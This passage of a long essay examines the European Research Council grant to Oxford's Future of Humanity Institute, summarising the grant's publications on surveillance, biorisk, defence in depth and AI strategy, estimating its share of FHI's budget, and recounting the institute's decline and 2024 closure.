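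The surveillance could easily be worse than the disaster it is meant to prevent. A government that can watch everyone may become impossible to remove, and permanent tyranny would count as an existential catastrophe under Bostrom's definition. The death of 15% of humanity would be horrific, but the survivors could probably rebuild. Someone who cares mostly about the long-term future could therefore accept the hypothesis and still reject the surveillance.

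Bostrom acknowledges this danger in the paper. He replies that he is describing what stability might require, and that any decision must also weigh the harms. He suggests technical and institutional safeguards to make abuse harder. He could add that a black ball can't be uninvented, so a society that rebuilt would face it again. This is enough to defend the hypothesis, but it doesn't tell a government whether to install the cameras. To decide that, the government would have to compare two speculative catastrophes without good probabilities for either, which is the kind of decision the grant was supposed to help with.

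### Biotechnology and layers of defence

In *Pricing Externalities to Balance Public Risks and Benefits of Research* (2017), Sebastian Farquhar, Cotton-Barratt and Snyder-Beattie proposed that the price of a dangerous experiment should include the risk to everyone else, for example through compulsory liability insurance. If an experiment had a 1-in-100,000 chance of causing a pandemic that costs $1 trillion, a fair premium would be at least $10 million. A funder might then prefer a safer experiment that answers the same question.

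Unlike a ban, this lets valuable research go ahead, and it gives insurers a reason to find out how safe a laboratory is. But if experts can't say whether the chance is 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 10 million, the premium could be anything from $100,000 to $1 billion. No insurer could pay for a global pandemic, so governments would probably have to back the scheme.

Sandberg and Cassidy Nelson (2020) asked whether the greater biological threat comes from a few powerful groups or many weak ones. In their model, an attacker must succeed at every step in a chain. In an invented example, one strong group has a 90% chance of success at each step, and 1,000 weak groups each have a 10% chance. With two steps, the weak groups would produce about 10 successes on average and the strong group 0.8. With five steps, the figures are 0.01 and 0.6. The weak groups matter most when the chain is short, so a technology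 that removes a step can shift the greater threat from strong groups to weak ones.

*Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (2020), by Cotton-Barratt, Max Daniel and Sandberg, has a similar structure. People can prevent a disaster from starting, stop it from becoming global, or make sure somebody survives it. If each of these layers has a 10% chance of failing once the earlier ones have failed, the chance that all three fail is 0.1%. Halving any one layer's chance of failing halves the chance that all three fail, so a government can start with whichever layer is cheapest to improve, without an exact estimate of the overall risk.

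### Artificial intelligence

Five of the publications deal wholly or partly with AI, more than with any other technology. Bostrom had finished *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* by April 2016. He thought sharing research and code would probably be good in the near term, because more people would benefit, but might be dangerous later, because a leading developer with rivals close behind would risk being overtaken if it slowed down for safety. Whether to share is now a practical question, since some companies release models that anyone can download and others keep their best ones private.

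Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe (2019) argue that when both sides in a conflict invest more, the extra investment can help attackers at first and defenders later. For example, when both sides have only weak tools for finding software flaws, better tools give attackers more ways in. Once the tools can find nearly every flaw, defenders can fix them before attackers use them.

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) expected AI to develop as a growing collection of services, such as translation and engineering design, each with a bounded task. One service would be developing new services, so AI could speed up its own progress without any single system improving itself. Drexler disagreed with much of the earlier work, including Bostrom's book, which had often imagined one very capable agent that pursues its own goals and rewrites itself.

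Translation shows why Drexler found this reassuring. A superhuman translator might need to know a lot about psychology, history and chemistry, but it would use that knowledge only to translate. He still saw plenty of danger in what people might do with such services. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2019) welcomed Drexler's 200-page report as an update on *Superintelligence*, but complained that the report's claims "start sounding the same after a while".

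Drexler was right that developers would use AI to automate AI research. He was less right in thinking that agents would add little of value. By 2026 companies were selling general-purpose models that carry out long tasks with little supervision. Customers would often rather hand over a whole job than coordinate a dozen services. But these agents are still products that a separate development process builds and updates, as Drexler described.

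*The Windfall Clause* (2020), by Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues, proposes that AI companies promise now to give away part of any enormous future profits, measured as a share of the world economy. Suppose a company agrees to donate 20% of profits above 1% of world output (about $850 billion when the report came out). If it made $2 trillion in a year, it would owe $230 billion. Signing costs little today because such profits are unlikely, and it might earn the company goodwill.

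A company that rich would be hard to hold to its word, and OpenAI's history gives some reason to doubt that it would keep it. In 2019 OpenAI capped its investors' returns and promised anything above the cap to its non-profit parent, but in 2025 it replaced the caps with ordinary shares and gave the non-profit a large stake. O'Keefe and colleagues wanted a binding contract partly because companies can revise looser promises.

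### Which papers belong to the grant

FHI had several funders, and its researchers didn't separate their projects by funder. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn thanked both the ERC and the Future of Life Institute for supporting their paper. When the extinction paper appeared in July 2019, it credited only Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, and Open Philanthropy. Over four months later, Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *Author Correction*, called those acknowledgements incomplete and added the ERC grant. EU rules require researchers to acknowledge such funding, which may explain the change. How much of the work each funder paid for is unknown.

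The April 2020 copy of the CORDIS record has 13 papers, two of which are missing from the current list. One proposed that advanced alien civilizations might be dormant while they wait for the universe to cool, and the other surveyed possible long-term futures for humanity. The current list has three items that the copy lacks: Drexler's report, the paper on pricing dangerous research, and Sandberg and Nelson's paper on biological attackers. The first two had been out for over a year by April 2020, so somebody added them late.

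Newberry and Ord's paper on the moral parliament is on neither list, although the grant helped pay for it and it is closer to Bostrom's original plan than most of the listed papers. The grant produced 14 to 17 publications, depending on whether one counts this paper and the two that disappeared.

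## The grant's share of FHI's budget, and its end

FHI's researchers often thanked several funders for the same paper, so the ERC's importance to the institute depends partly on how much other money FHI had.

### FHI's other funders

FHI had a fairly small budget in its first decade. Most of its money came from the Oxford Martin School, first through the founding grant and its extensions, then through a grant for a programme on future technology. That second grant may be why the school gives two end dates for its support, 2012 on its page about the institute and 2015 in *£13.3m boost for Oxford’s Future of Humanity Institute* (2018).

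After 2016 FHI's largest funder was Open Philanthropy, an American grant-maker whose money comes mostly from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. The table shows FHI's main sources of income. The Open Philanthropy figures are the grant-maker's own, and most of the others come from Sandberg.

| Funder | Amount | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Oxford Martin School, founding grant and extensions | £1.3 million | 2006–2012 |
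| Oxford Martin School, future technology programme | £1.2 million | 2012–2014 |
| Amlin (insurer) | £0.9 million | 2013–2016 |
| Private donors | £0.76 million | before 2016 |
| Future of Life Institute | $1.8 million | awarded 2015 |
| European Research Council | €2.07 million | 2015–2021 |
| Open Philanthropy, general support | £1.62 million | awarded 2017 |
| Open Philanthropy, catastrophic risks | up to £13.43 million | awarded 2018, for three years |

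Sandberg also splits FHI's funding for 2005 to 2016 into 60% from the Martin School, 20% from Amlin and 20% from private donors. These shares match the first four rows of the table and add up to 100%, so they leave out the ERC, although its grant began in October 2015. The grant's first 15 months were worth about £400,000, which would be at most 9% of the 2005 to 2016 total if included. The split also omits the Future of Life Institute's money and the EU's earlier payments for ENHANCE.

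Cherwell's *Institute accused of ‘eugenics on steroids’ shut down by Oxford University* reports that Elon Musk gave £1 million in 2015 for research on AI. This is probably the same money as the Future of Life Institute's $1.5 million award for FHI's AI centre. Musk paid for most of the Future of Life Institute's grants that year, and its award was worth roughly £1 million at the time.

### Estimating the share

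FHI did not publish annual accounts that show the ERC's share, but it is possible to estimate it for early 2017. In *Future of Humanity Institute — General Support* (2017), Open Philanthropy put FHI's income and its spending at around £1 million a year each. It named the ERC as a current funder and said that academic grants supplied most of the money. At £0.86 to the euro, about the rate at the time, and with the grant spread evenly over its five planned years:

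€2,066,976 ÷ 5 ≈ €413,400 a year

€413,400 × 0.86 ≈ £356,000 a year

£356,000 ÷ £1,000,000 ≈ 36%

This is probably a little high. The institute was growing and expected to spend about £1.3 million that year (Future of Humanity Institute, 2017), which would lower the share to 27%.

Overheads took about a fifth of the grant, which left around £284,000 a year for the research itself. Neither FHI nor Open Philanthropy says whether its total for the institute includes overheads. If the totals leave them out, the ERC's share was between 22% and 28%. A reasonable estimate is that the ERC provided a quarter to a third of FHI's budget in 2017, which made it one of the institute's main funders that year.

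The grant was in euros, but FHI paid its staff in pounds, so the grant covered more of its costs after the pound fell sharply following the Brexit referendum in June 2016. The full sum was worth about £1.5 million when the ERC announced the award in mid-2015 and nearly £1.8 million by early 2017, more than Bostrom could have expected when he applied.

### After the 2018 award

For its second large award, Open Philanthropy recommended up to £13,428,434 over three years, or almost £4.5 million a year (*Future of Humanity Institute — Work on Global Catastrophic Risks*, 2018). The ERC's £356,000 is 8% of that annual amount.

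But £4.5 million a year was a maximum, and FHI never came close to spending it. The University of Oxford's *£13.3m boost for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute* describes £6 million committed up front, with the rest dependent on hiring. Open Philanthropy had committed $12.25 million as of its last update to the amount, in January 2021. At $1.30 to the pound, that is about £9.4 million, or 70% of the £13.3 million. FHI could not use even all the committed money. Sandberg writes that a large part of the award stayed unspent because the Faculty of Philosophy had little administrative capacity for hiring and later froze it.

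Awards and spending can also differ because some of the money is saved. FHI planned to put £1 million of the 2017 grant into reserves, so most of the grant wasn't meant for that year's salaries.

Staff numbers allow a better estimate of the ERC's share after 2018. FHI had about 24 people at the end of 2016, including research associates, and around 40 staff at its peak just before the pandemic. If spending rose in proportion from £1.3 million, it reached about £2.2 million a year, and the ERC supplied roughly 16% of it. This estimate is crude, since associates may have cost FHI nothing and the new staff included many junior researchers, but it is more realistic than 8%.

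### Restricted and unrestricted money

The ERC grant was restricted money, which the university could spend only on the project the ERC had approved. FHI had very little unrestricted money, which it could spend on whatever it thought most useful. In March 2017 its unrestricted reserves were about £327,000, enough to run the institute for four months.

Reserves let an institute keep staff between grants. In 2012, according to *Room for more funding at the Future of Humanity Institute*, FHI was paying Sandberg and Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, from "non-assigned" funds until it could secure grants for them. Open Philanthropy hoped that larger reserves would also let FHI make job offers that didn't depend on the result of a grant application.

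FHI had complained about this problem for years. In an online comment that Sandberg quotes, a member of the institute wrote that "we have to chase academic funding pots", and that this forced FHI to do some less relevant work. The commenter also feared that this work would discourage private donors from giving and leave FHI even more dependent on academic grants.

The Amlin collaboration shows how a funder could shape the research. Insurers rely on the same few mathematical models of catastrophes, and Amlin wanted to know whether an error in one could hurt many insurers at once. By 2015 the collaboration had produced a scoring system for this kind of risk. Sandberg found the work useful but "not a natural fit", and FHI later passed it on to another Oxford institute.

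The ERC grant was a much better fit, because Bostrom had proposed the question himself. Its restrictions also seem to have been loose in practice. The team dropped geoengineering as a case study and credited the grant with papers on subjects as different as decision theory and the profits of AI companies. Sandberg advises that long-term funding with few limits on topic is worth more than a large sum. By that standard, five years of ERC money for a broad question was fairly good funding, even if FHI would have preferred no conditions.

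Academic grants may also have helped FHI inside Oxford. Niel Bowerman, its assistant director from 2015 to 2017, told Asterisk that the Faculty valued well-cited papers in prestigious journals, whereas FHI valued ideas that could improve the world. According to Asterisk, this mismatch grew as FHI attracted money with fewer obligations. Any philosophy department would recognise a competitive European grant as a success, but it is unknown whether this one improved the Faculty's opinion of FHI.

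### The last reporting period

The grant's last reporting period closed on 31 March 2021, six months after the planned end. CORDIS gives no reason for the extension, and neither Bostrom nor Oxford is known to have explained it publicly. The most likely cause is the pandemic, which closed offices, stopped travel and led to extra time for many research projects. The timing fits, because the April 2020 copy of the record in *UnPrEDICT* still has the original end date. Alternatively, the project may have had money left over. Such an extension normally adds time but no money, which would lower the grant's average to about €376,000 a year.

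The final summary on CORDIS still describes much future work. Some of the promised papers had already appeared, but two by Sandberg and colleagues on anthropic shadow were never added to the list of publications, although the summary describes anthropic bias as the main focus of the period's work on factual uncertainty. One was about whether people underestimate the risk of nuclear war because everyone who studies the near misses lives in a world where the war didn't happen. The other was about natural threats to the biosphere.

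The team also promised a paper on moral uncertainty about digital minds, meaning AI systems or simulated brains that might have interests of their own. In 2022 Bostrom and Carl Shulman published *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, which discusses some of the same topics but is not listed among the grant's publications.

The most interesting missing item is an "agent-based metamodel" of decisions about new technology. In an agent-based model, a computer simulates many decision-makers who each follow simple rules and affect one another. Bostrom's team wanted to give these agents different rules, including versions of the precautionary principle and of its opposite, the "proactionary" principle, which favours the freedom to innovate. The team would then have compared how well society did under each rule, a test that Bostrom's original plan lacked.

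It could also have shown what happens when regulators disagree. Suppose ten countries independently judge the same dangerous experiment, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly approving it. The chance that at least one approves it is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. A rule that is cautious enough for one regulator can therefore be much too weak for ten. A simulation could have tested whether stricter rules or better communication between regulators would fix this, though the result would have depended heavily on the harms and benefits the team assumed.

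Neither the model nor the "theoretical and policy framework" is known to have been published. The framework, which was supposed to combine moral and factual uncertainty, was the main purpose of the grant. Neither appears among the key papers that the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) listed when it closed. That list is selective, so a working paper could exist, but FHI would probably have included a finished replacement for the precautionary principle.

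The summary also promised a workshop on new biosecurity risks in mid-2020 and a conference on information hazards towards the end of the project. There is no public record that either took place. The workshop would have fallen in the first months of the pandemic, when FHI's biosecurity team was busy with COVID-19. The team could have held it online, or in private, as researchers sometimes do with sensitive subjects.

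The team had four and a half years to work on the framework before the pandemic, so the pandemic doesn't fully explain why it is missing. Open Philanthropy may have identified part of the problem in 2017, when it observed that FHI's junior researchers got little attention from anyone acting as a principal investigator, and relatively little guidance from Bostrom. It thought this was a deliberate choice, and not necessarily a bad one, because Bostrom's own work was so valuable. But a framework joining moral philosophy to biosecurity and AI needed someone to bring the separate papers together, and under the ERC's rules that was Bostrom's job.

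### The freeze and the closure

FHI is not known to have won another ERC grant. Brexit had made an application less attractive, because UK institutions could not fully rejoin the EU's research programme until 2024. According to FHI's closing statement, the Faculty of Philosophy also froze the institute's fundraising and hiring from 2020. Asterisk dates the hiring freeze to late 2020, when UnPrEDICT still had a few months to run.

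Asterisk reports that FHI sometimes negotiated exceptions to the freeze, and in 2021 Open Philanthropy still recommended $3.1 million, paid through the university, for FHI's programmes for early-career researchers. But by June 2022 the institute had shrunk to its 2017 headcount. Its AI governance team had left in 2021 to become an independent organisation, partly to escape the Faculty's restrictions.

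A lack of money doesn't explain this decline. FHI had a large award that it couldn't fully spend, and at least one funder willing to give more. Losing about £350,000 a year when the ERC grant ended is very unlikely to have caused the institute to close three years later.

FHI's former staff mostly blame bureaucracy. They joked about a unit of effort called "the Oxford", equal to reading and writing 308 emails. That was how many it took to get one small grant into FHI's account after the funder and the university had approved it. Asterisk also describes a COVID-19 forecasting project that couldn't expand because accepting the grant and hiring outside programmers would have been too difficult for the university.

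The university also had complaints. FHI had grown larger than the faculty that housed it, and most of its staff weren't philosophers. Staff used Gmail instead of the university's email system and travelled without filling in risk assessments. In one case, they forgot to cancel a guest's SIM card and left the faculty with the bill. These were small matters, but Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who had once helped run the institute, wrote that FHI "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative". When Owen Cotton-Barratt resigned in August 2021, he criticised Bostrom in a letter for putting his own research ahead of FHI's relations with the university. Sandberg also accepts some of the blame, and writes that FHI put too little effort into university politics.

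In January 2023 Bostrom published an apology for a racist email he had written in 1996. The university suspended him while it investigated. In August it told him it did not consider him a racist and believed his apology was sincere, and he returned to work. Later that year the Faculty decided not to renew the contracts of FHI's remaining staff, and the institute closed on 16 April 2024.

Oxford has said little about why it closed FHI. A spokesperson told Cherwell that the closure had been a "difficult decision" and thanked FHI's researchers for an important contribution. In a statement to Asterisk, the university said that it regularly considers "the best structures for conducting our academic research". Bostrom has given a more specific account, which Oxford has not contradicted. He said the university told him that it lacked the operational capacity to manage FHI and that the email had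 played no part in the decision.
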